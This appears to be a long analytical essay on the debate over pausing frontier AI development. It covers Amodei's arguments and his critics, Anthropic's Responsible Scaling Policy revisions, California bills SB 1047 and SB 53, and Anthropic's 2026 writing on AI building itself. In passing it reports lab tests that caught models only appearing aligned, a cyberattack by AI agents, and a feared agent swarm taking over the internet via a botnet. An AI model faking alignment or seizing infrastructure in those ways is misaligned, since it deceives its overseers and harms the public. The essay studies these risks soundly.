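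Carlsmith worries that many versions of an international halt would concentrate power and centralize AI development, especially if the same institutions decided when development could resume. Halt advocates would need to answer this worry about authoritarian power even if China signed a treaty and every country complied.

### Cures and growth

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In September, he wrote that he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right about the cures, a halt would mean that some people die of illnesses AI would soon have cured. In 2025, Collison had put a stronger version of this argument to him, asking whether the big risk might be that slightly wrong regulation would slow AI and deprive people of its benefits.

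Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, strongly disagrees. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that the harm from stopping AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from stopping it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would hardly forget about something so useful. She compares those who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

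In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause could stop superintelligence from ever being developed. Wolajacy attributes recent progress to steadily improving hardware and a huge surge of investment, and argues that investors scare easily, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period of little funding from which it would be difficult to restart. Wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. But by wolajacy's own account, hardware would keep improving after the investors left, which suggests that a pause would delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

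How much a delay matters also depends on whose interests count and how long it lasts. Paul Christiano, a former colleague of Amodei's at OpenAI, argued in 2014 that material progress must level off eventually, so speeding it up now does very little for people in the distant future, whereas extinction would take everything from them. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today will give the delay more weight, but must still weigh the lives AI might save against the chance that it kills those same people. A two-year halt would delay Amodei's cures by roughly two years. If the halt lasted for the decades that MIRI contemplates, the cures would come too late for many people now alive, though MIRI's treaty would let everyone keep using existing AI.

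### Evidence of danger and the use of extra time

In January, Amodei asked for stronger evidence of danger before governments did much more, and for enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work. He pointed out that regulations often backfire, especially when the technology is changing quickly. In the meantime, he wanted limited rules that would help people find out whether they needed stronger ones.

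One of the best replies to this comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement it published two weeks before the open letter asking for a six-month pause. Anthropic warned that if safety turns out to be unsolvable, the world might still look safe until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that people should always act as though they may be in such a world "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". By that rule, a lack of evidence of danger does not justify continuing.

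The AI Futures Project has a similar objection to a popular form of pacing that lets a company deploy a model only after it convinces outside auditors that the model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover adds that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, a government that strictly required such a case would halt dangerous models, while one that waited for proof of danger would let them through.

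In Amodei's defence, he changed his policy after the attack by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The actual attack served as a warning and did little economic harm, but Anthropic's reasoning from 2023 suggests that the next warning may do more.

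Amodei also objects to the timing of the pause proposed in 2023. He argues that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because the models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the dangers of powerful AI would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

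Anthropic had already argued in *Core views* that many of its most serious concerns might arise only with near-human-level systems, and that some safety methods work only on large models. But in this argument, a pause is only time for experiments. The Future of Life Institute had wanted the six months so that companies could agree on how to proceed, which didn't require better models. Amodei now lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too. Anthropic itself wrote that spring that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, though it felt obliged to prepare for a much faster one.

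This argument no longer holds, whatever its merits in 2023. Amodei himself says researchers now have plenty to do with extra time, which is a reason to slow down. It would be an equally good reason to pause, as long as researchers could keep studying existing models.

### The belief that AI can be safe, and the promise to stop

All of this depends on how likely developers are to make AI safe. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, what safeguards they add and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks "very small". He also expects well-made AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build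 carelessly or use maliciously.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz calls it the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, and accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. Lifland doubts the theory will hold for superintelligence. He doesn't believe researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align such a system, even if AI does much of the safety research. Even if Amodei is right that the odds depend on people's choices, that doesn't count against a halt, because people could choose to halt until the methods are ready.

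Amodei promises that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". The promise has a history. In 2023 Anthropic described three kinds of world:

- In an optimistic scenario, existing safety techniques are already largely good enough.
- In an intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In a pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one.

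In a pessimistic world, Anthropic would gather the evidence and sound the alarm. In a "near-pessimistic" one, it wrote, the right course could be to concentrate everyone's efforts on safety research, "halting AI progress in the meantime". Amodei's 2026 promise is firmer in one respect, because it commits Anthropic to stopping whatever others do. But its trigger is narrower, because it applies if Anthropic decides that safe AI is impossible. It doesn't cover the world most halt advocates think we live in, where safe AI is possible but developers probably won't achieve it in time.

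Anthropic has suggested two kinds of evidence that might count in favor of halting. In *Core views*, it wrote that a failure to develop better safety techniques would be a key indicator that the problem is insoluble. In July 2025, Amodei said he would tell everyone to stop if the gap between capabilities and alignment techniques widened. He added that after a few years of such a gap he would be "advocating for us to slow down a lot". He thinks something like this has since happened, and he has called for slowing down. But he did not say how far ahead capabilities would have to get before he would call for stopping.

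*Core views* doesn't attach probabilities to the scenarios either, and *How I think developers of frontier AI systems and regulators* (2026), an essay by a self-described layperson, argues that this is its main omission. Suppose an evaluator thinks Anthropic's safety measures will probably work, but sees a 1% chance that its next model will cause human extinction. Under Anthropic's categories, this would be an intermediate scenario, in which work continues. The essay would treat it as near-pessimistic and have work stop, and would let nobody build a system with more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Nobody can measure risks that small for a new kind of technology, so this standard would probably amount to an indefinite halt. Still, any promise to stop needs some threshold, and Anthropic's doesn't have one.

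In July 2025 Mann, one of Anthropic's leaders, said the evidence pointed to the intermediate scenario. He thought the pessimistic scenario was less likely because alignment techniques seemed to be working, and the optimistic one less likely because laboratory tests had caught models that only appeared to be aligned. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe or another extremely bad outcome from AI between 0 and 10%. Amodei's estimate is higher, at 10 to 25%. These figures cover AI from all developers, not just Anthropic's next model, but evidently neither man thinks odds like these require his company to stop.

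### The dispute over stopping unilaterally

On 31 October 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers among people worried about AI, published *Against SURA*, an attack on a position he named "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (Alexander, 2026). He defines its supporters as people who believe that companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if the race continues without them, that these companies' employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI whether or not others do.

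Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause that he hopes would last decades. His fallback is Plan C, in which the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as possible and then pause together just before superintelligence. They would use their whole lead, perhaps two months or six, to study alignment with the help of very advanced models, and release a hopefully safe system just before their less careful rivals caught up. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if there is no global pause. He objects to SURA because it destroys Plan C while making Plan A little or no more likely. If the careful companies stop and their safety researchers quit, they will have neither the lead nor the researchers that Plan C requires.

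Three days later Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied that Alexander had picked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a better one. A leading company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and refine that definition later with other companies and governments. Staff would move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

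Irving also disputes the idea that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. To keep that promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies rarely do. A company that has already stopped at least gives the others something definite to react to.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the simpler principle that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He grants what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and humanity may well have to survive without one. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee followed SURA in full, but he distinguishes this from a few more people quitting and speaking out.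 He thinks resignations from major labs do raise the alarm, and that advancing capabilities uses up time everyone needs. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he isn't certain.

Plan C also requires a lead long enough to be useful. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic is in effect following such a plan. CA23 sees several benefits, including that Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic to end up less than a month ahead, which would leave very little time to solve alignment. So short a lead would also make Irving's pause riskier for Anthropic, because rivals could overtake it before it knew whether they would pause too, though it would also have less to lose by trying.

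In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He argues that it amounts to accelerating because "we are the good guys", which openly nationalistic accelerationists also propose. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everybody followed them. A rule that people confident of their own goodness should race ahead fails that test, because their opponents are just as confident. He claims only medium confidence in this argument. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* by Pace (2026), Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one.

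Alexander's case helps Anthropic only in part. If he is right, the company has a good reason not to stop alone. But he wants the coordinated global pause that Amodei calls undesirable.

### The fallacy of the middle ground

When Amodei writes that Anthropic has "sought a middle way", he invites readers to trust its policy because it avoids two extremes. Inferring that a position is right because it lies between two others is the fallacy of the middle ground. Amodei also gives other reasons, and a simple calculation can show how much his case depends on them.

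All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a catastrophe, in which everything is lost, counts as a loss of 100, and that people can choose speed, pacing or halting. Speed brings a 20% chance of catastrophe and no delay. Pacing brings a 15% chance, and the delay adds a loss of 2. Halting brings a 3% chance, but the delay adds a loss of 20. The expected loss is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by 100, plus the loss from delay.

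| Invented assumptions | Speed | Pacing | Halting | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 20 + 0 = 20 | 15 + 2 = 17 | 3 + 20 = 23 | Pacing |
| Halting's delay costs only 10 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 15 + 2 = 17 | 3 + 10 = 13 | Halting |
| Pacing cuts the risk only to 19% | 20 + 0 = 20 | 19 + 2 = 21 | 3 + 20 = 23 | Speed |

Pacing is the middle option in every row, but it is the best choice only in the first. In the last row, it is the worse of the two ways to keep building, because it requires some sacrifice and prevents almost nothing.

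People who disagree about halting mostly disagree about which numbers belong in the table. Grace would make the loss from delay tiny, and wolajacy would make it enormous. Lifland doubts that domestic pacing alone would lower the risk nearly enough, while Amodei thinks careful development can make it very small. The calculation should also account for Amodei's doubts about enforcement. If the halt in the second row has only an even chance of holding, and the world goes back to full speed at once if it fails, the expected loss is halfway between 13 and 20, or 16.5, which is still slightly better than pacing. That small advantage could easily disappear if a failed halt also handed the lead to an authoritarian state.

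## Conditional pause promises and state safety bills, 2023 to early 2026

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if nobody could build AI safely doesn't specify a threshold. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy was more definite. From September 2023 to February 2026, it committed Anthropic to holding back any model that was too dangerous for the safeguards then in place. That commitment offered halt advocates more than anything else in Anthropic's middle position.

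### How the policy worked

Anthropic built the policy from what it calls if-then commitments, which work in three steps:

1. Anthropic tests its models for specified dangerous capabilities. One threshold is the ability to give people with only a basic technical education significant help in making a biological weapon.
2. If a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic must adopt a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. It calls each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL.
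3. If those safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic must hold back until they are.

Anthropic wrote in its September 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner and critic of Anthropic, quotes a passage from the policy's first version in which the company promised to manage its finances so that it could stop training if necessary, while its partners kept the models they already had.

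Anthropic described ASL-2, which covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 in detail. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. The strictest part of the promise therefore concerned models that did not yet exist and safeguards that nobody had specified.

### An offer to halt advocates and sceptics

Anthropic modelled its policy on a framework from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) addresses both people who want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry. With accurate enough tests, development stops if dangerous capabilities appear and continues if they don't, so the two groups don't have to agree on how likely that is.

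The original wording, preserved in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, called this "a pragmatic middle ground". Some readers complained that the organization would seem to be offering conditional pauses as a good replacement for an immediate global pause. A month later, it changed the phrase to "broad appeal" and added that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. The readers' worry was reasonable, because Amodei had just explained Anthropic's policy on a podcast by placing it between two extremes.

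Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the thinking behind RSPs, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause immediately. But he thought a global pause would be costly and was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, while very good RSPs might cut the risk to a tenth. Even then, he conceded, people could fairly complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible". He supported voluntary policies because he expected them to lead to effective regulation, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made regulation harder.

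Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), addressed pause advocates in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He hoped that companies would make the commitments first and that governments would then turn them into law. Under his proposal, a developer whose model might be capable of taking over would eventually have to understand the model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception before scaling further. Even people who wanted a permanent stop could use RSPs, he argued, by setting thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet.

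Hubinger also argued that companies would agree to strict conditions more easily if these applied only to future models, because people give up potential future value more willingly than value they already have. He was probably right, but if so, the promise would become harder to keep as those models got closer.

### The objections of 2023

Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, objected to how RSPs affected public debate. They said that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but endorsed RSPs much more loudly. As a result, they said, others told them they were in the minority even among people worried about AI. They accused Amodei and ARC Evals of making a moratorium look extreme, and said that people who hid their belief that progress should stop were lying.

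Readers replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. That is fair, and Christiano published his views on a pause that same month. *We're not ready*, by an RSP advocate married to Anthropic's president, also addressed the subject, after several people had asked for a public answer. But the readers' reply deals only with the charge of dishonesty. People who sincerely call a policy the middle ground can still make a moratorium look fringe.

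Other critics attacked the design of RSPs. Writing for ControlAI and Conjecture, Miotti (2023) argued in *Taking control* that RSPs reversed the normal burden of proof, since auditors had to show that a model was dangerous instead of the company showing that it was safe. He also argued that nobody outside the company could enforce the policy, that nobody knew what safeguards the most advanced systems would need, and that no set of tests could cover every dangerous capability. Miotti wanted a global cap on the computing power used in training, with work above the cap confined to one international institution.

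Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, compared RSPs with risk management in other industries, where organizations first decide how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor designs in which core damage should occur no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic gave no such figure, so nobody could say whether a model that passed its tests was safe enough. Campos proposed renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

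Both men also objected to an escape clause that METR had suggested. It would let a developer continue scaling if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Campos thought the clause destroyed the commitments. Miotti pointed out that each company would decide for itself which competitors were irresponsible enough to justify using the clause.

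Anthropic later accepted part of the criticism about the burden of proof. From October 2024, it had to make the case that a model was well short of a threshold or else treat the model as having crossed it. But it still set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and it kept enforcement inside the company.

### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But Samin found that this version had dropped two supporting promises, to plan financially for a pause and to define the ASL-4 tests before training any ASL-3 model. He complains that Anthropic announced neither change. The changelog supports his complaint, as its October 2024 entry mentions neither change, and Anthropic acknowledged dropping the ASL-4 commitment only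 in the March 2025 entry.

Hubinger has replied to critics that Anthropic did specify its ASL-4 thresholds and tested Claude Opus 4 against them before releasing it. He is right that the 2025 policy contained a higher threshold for weapons, but Anthropic had left the safeguards required at that threshold to "a future update".

Some of the loosening followed Anthropic's failures to comply. Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates lists several small lapses from the first year, including a round of tests finished three days late. The company responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk.

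Anthropic made its next revision in May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. It narrowed the security those protections had to provide, so that they no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had or could request access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat it had in mind came from large numbers of users, who were more likely to get round a model's safeguards than to steal it. Samin cites Ryan Greenblatt's view that the change might be a significant reduction in security. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but the timing makes it look as if the company was adjusting the standard to what it could meet.

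Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) remained strict about holding back. Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security. If temporary protections also failed, it would withdraw a released model from use or, if the problem was theft, delete the weights. A footnote kept a version of METR's escape clause. If a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

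Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard at what it considered a reasonable cost by developing increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP. So the promise affected what companies built, although Anthropic had not yet had to choose between keeping it and staying competitive.

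### The new wording of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the entire industry. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations, and wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

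| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic restricts the model and pauses training of equally capable ones | Anthropic has no general duty to wait |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | The same rule applies | Anthropic delays until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
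| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | The same rule applies | Anthropic delays until it matches them |
| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements | Anthropic may continue, but must explain its reasons |

Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported, but it kept two narrower ones in an appendix. The commitment to delay while clearly in the lead resembles Scott Alexander's Plan C. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, whereas the older policy had limited Anthropic's discretion.

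In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and had turned towards competitiveness. Third, it might be impossible for any company to meet the higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

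The policy itself also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These reasons are serious, but both critics and supporters had foreseen most of them in 2023. METR had warned that the tests might not be good enough and that reckless rivals might rush ahead. Miotti had said that the safeguards didn't exist. Under Hubinger's plan, a missing safeguard would make a company stop. Anthropic now treated the difficulty of producing the safeguards on its own as a reason not to require them of itself.

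To its credit, Anthropic did not disguise the retreat. It could have defined ASL-4 so loosely that it would always comply, and it refused because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also took on new duties:

- It must publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade itself on them, though it says these are not "hard commitments". One goal was to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour.
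- Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, including any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry.
- Outside experts must review that report if it covers a highly capable model and omits important information. No model required such a review in February 2026, although Anthropic was already running pilots.
- If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve it.

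A reformist might well prefer this to the old policy, because outsiders learn more, and more regularly. A halt advocate would consider it a bad trade, because a company can publish an excellent account of a danger while continuing to create it.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He thought it was oversimplified, but not wrong, to say that Anthropic had given in to competitive pressure. One reader of the 2023 announcement had already doubted that Anthropic would pause until its safeguards were sufficient. In early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's post argued that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", though RSPs enforced by international regulation might be.

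### SB 1047

The other half of the 2023 plan was for governments to make the companies' promises binding. California came close to doing this in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols, and early versions would have let the state sue them for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred.

Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. In a detailed and hostile account of the company's lobbying, Samin quotes its request to "focus the bill on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Anthropic opposed a new state agency with power to set safety requirements, and enforcement before harm was imminent. Samin says the company also wanted to remove whistleblower protections and a requirement for customer checks that hardly affected Anthropic but did affect Amazon,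 one of its main investors.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to write them into law. Its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and still "uncovered many ambiguities" when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic also said that an agency with no experience building frontier models might do more harm than good. The company later revised its policy repeatedly, which supports this argument. But a legislature could have required each company to follow its own protocol, and let officials audit compliance, without deciding what every protocol should contain. Samin says Anthropic opposed even such audits.

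By Samin's count, legislators met five of Anthropic's requests in full and three in part, and rejected one. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it the following month. Samin points out that letters of support in California normally have "support" in the subject line and Amodei's did not, although Anthropic had stated its position in the subject line of its earlier letter. He thinks this let the company tell its staff that it had backed the bill and tell Amazon that it hadn't.

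Samin also accuses Anthropic of trying to kill SB 1047, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Anthropic weakened the bill. He relies partly on unnamed sources and partly on the breadth of the proposed amendments, which would have given more committees a chance to block the bill. Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, called that a cynical manoeuvre, while Anthropic said it wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. Samin grants that the other leading companies behaved worse and that the final letter did more good than silence would have. Newsom's veto suggests that a stricter bill would have had less chance, though it does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had supported one without reservations.

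### SB 53 and the attempt to block state laws

Anthropic can make a better case with SB 53, Wiener's next bill, which it endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. Anthropic says that encouraging such transparency laws was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, agrees that company frameworks provided a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

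A company adopted a practice, its rivals copied it, and legislators then required it, which is roughly how Amodei describes the race to the top. Lighter rules passed after heavier ones had failed. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to reach any particular level of safety before they train a model, and each developer largely decides how demanding its framework will be. Anthropic covers its legal obligations in a separate compliance document, so the law did not keep the old pause promise in place. In Hubinger's plan, governments would have set their own strict conditions.

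In June 2025, Amodei opposed the ten-year moratorium on state regulation, which would have prevented laws like SB 53. Samin points out that in the article opposing it, Amodei wanted state laws "narrowly focused on transparency". In July 2023, he had told the Senate that models should undergo mandatory tests and audits during training and pass certain standards before release. Samin also reports, without naming a source, that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark urged a congressman in December 2024 to override state AI laws. Clark also warned that fines under the RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies, although the bill then covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

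Anthropic might answer that it learned from SB 1047 what legislators would accept, and that disclosure has to come first because nobody can write good safety standards without knowing what companies are doing. Neither answer explains Clark's warning, but together they make the preference for lighter laws more than a pretext. Halt advocates would still be waiting for those safety standards, with no date set for them.

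### Samin's case against relying on Anthropic's word

Samin sees the lobbying and the RSP changes as part of a pattern in which Anthropic's leaders give reassurances and later abandon them. He reports that two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did advance the frontier. Some employees say the company never explicitly committed to holding back. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has published a written commitment.

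His complaint about secret severance agreements is easier to check. Some departing employees had to promise never to criticize Anthropic and never to reveal the promise. After Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disclosed the practice, Anthropic said in July 2024 that it was removing the terms and would not enforce them. It called some of the earlier agreements unclear, but Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, confirmed that his was explicit. Critics did win a lasting reform on this issue, since the RSP now forbids agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns.

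Samin also doubts that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could restrain the company, because an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent the directors the trust appoints from dismissing the chief executive. Later, in April 2026, Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But under version 3.0, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the board only has to consult the trust before approving changes to the policy.

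### Whether the promise held

Anthropic withdrew the promise that most appealed to halt advocates. It had kept the promise while the required safeguards were manageable, but dropped it before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to become very difficult or impossible. Because the company never reached those levels under the old rules, it did not break the promise in the narrow sense of training a model those rules prohibited. But a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected compliance to become hard.

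That doesn't prove the company was insincere in 2023. The escape clause was public from the start, and someone who believed that a lone pause would make the world less safe would have wanted to use it. Still, Hubinger had advised pause advocates to put their conditions into these policies, and by February 2026 those who took his advice had no general promise left. The remaining delays apply when Anthropic is clearly ahead, or when all its closest rivals are at least as careful, which is when waiting would least harm its competitive position.

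## What Anthropic adopted from calls to slow down, June to December 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to hold back models too dangerous for its safeguards. By June it was writing about pauses again. By the end of November it had postponed training its next model, promised to try a limit on how soon each new model may help build the next, and proposed a law that would let the government block training. Most of this change appears in five documents: a company publication, three essays by Amodei, and a letter from employees across the industry.

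### The option of a pause

In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue that AI is already speeding up its own development. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark concede that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each release, Claude rewrites the code for training a small AI model to make it run faster. Claude achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

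Claude was weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone down a wrong path. The newest model's choice was better than the researcher's 64% of the time, but where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better in only about 20% of cases. Favaro and Clark conclude that companies are probably heading for a period in which AI does most of the work and people still set the direction. Full recursive self-improvement could follow, and they say they have no good intuitions about what that would look like.

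They therefore want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research can keep up. The Anthropic Institute would study how developers could check that their rivals had stopped. If such checks existed, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

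These conditions are demanding because several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever cheated might take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides, all of which Favaro and Clark leave open. They point out that countries have managed such verification before, as with the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but that it took decades. They admit that a single company could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change who is in front.

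"We expect that we would" is a forecast more than a promise, and it depends on a system of checks that nobody has built. It still goes further than Amodei's January essay, in which he called even a substantial slowdown untenable because rivals would carry on. Anthropic was now offering to work on that obstacle, which is consistent with thinking a pause desirable but not yet feasible. In November, however, Amodei still called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Perhaps he meant an immediate pause and Favaro and Clark meant a future one, but the company has not made that distinction very clear.

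### ControlAI's charge of deliberate vagueness

Many readers of Anthropic's text missed the word "option". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. The Internet Governance Project (IGP 2026), which doubts that self-improving software would become all-powerful, read it as an attempt to revive the 2023 pause campaign. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported more accurately that Anthropic wanted companies to be ready to slow down.

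ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, published a correction the following week titled *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. It accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of a deliberate public relations method. ControlAI says the companies acknowledge many risks and benefits without committing to anything specific. They also express concern to worried employees, politicians and the public while encouraging investors and technology enthusiasts to expect rapid progress, so each audience thinks the company shares its priorities.

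ControlAI's main evidence is an interview Clark gave to CNN. When Anderson Cooper asked whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or pause, Clark began by saying "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI contrasts Anthropic's hedged language about pausing with how plainly the company talks about pursuing self-improvement, and compares its conduct to how the oil industry defended leaded petrol and the tobacco industry defended cigarettes.

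Readers raised several objections. One checked the full interview and found that Clark went on to say he was driving a car with an accelerator and no brake, and that people might one day want to take their foot off the accelerator. ControlAI had also accused him of avoiding the subject of losing control of AI, but he ended that answer by asking how people could keep control of huge fleets of fast AI scientists. The same reader pointed out that Anthropic had made a modest commitment to organize discussions about coordination and publish the results.

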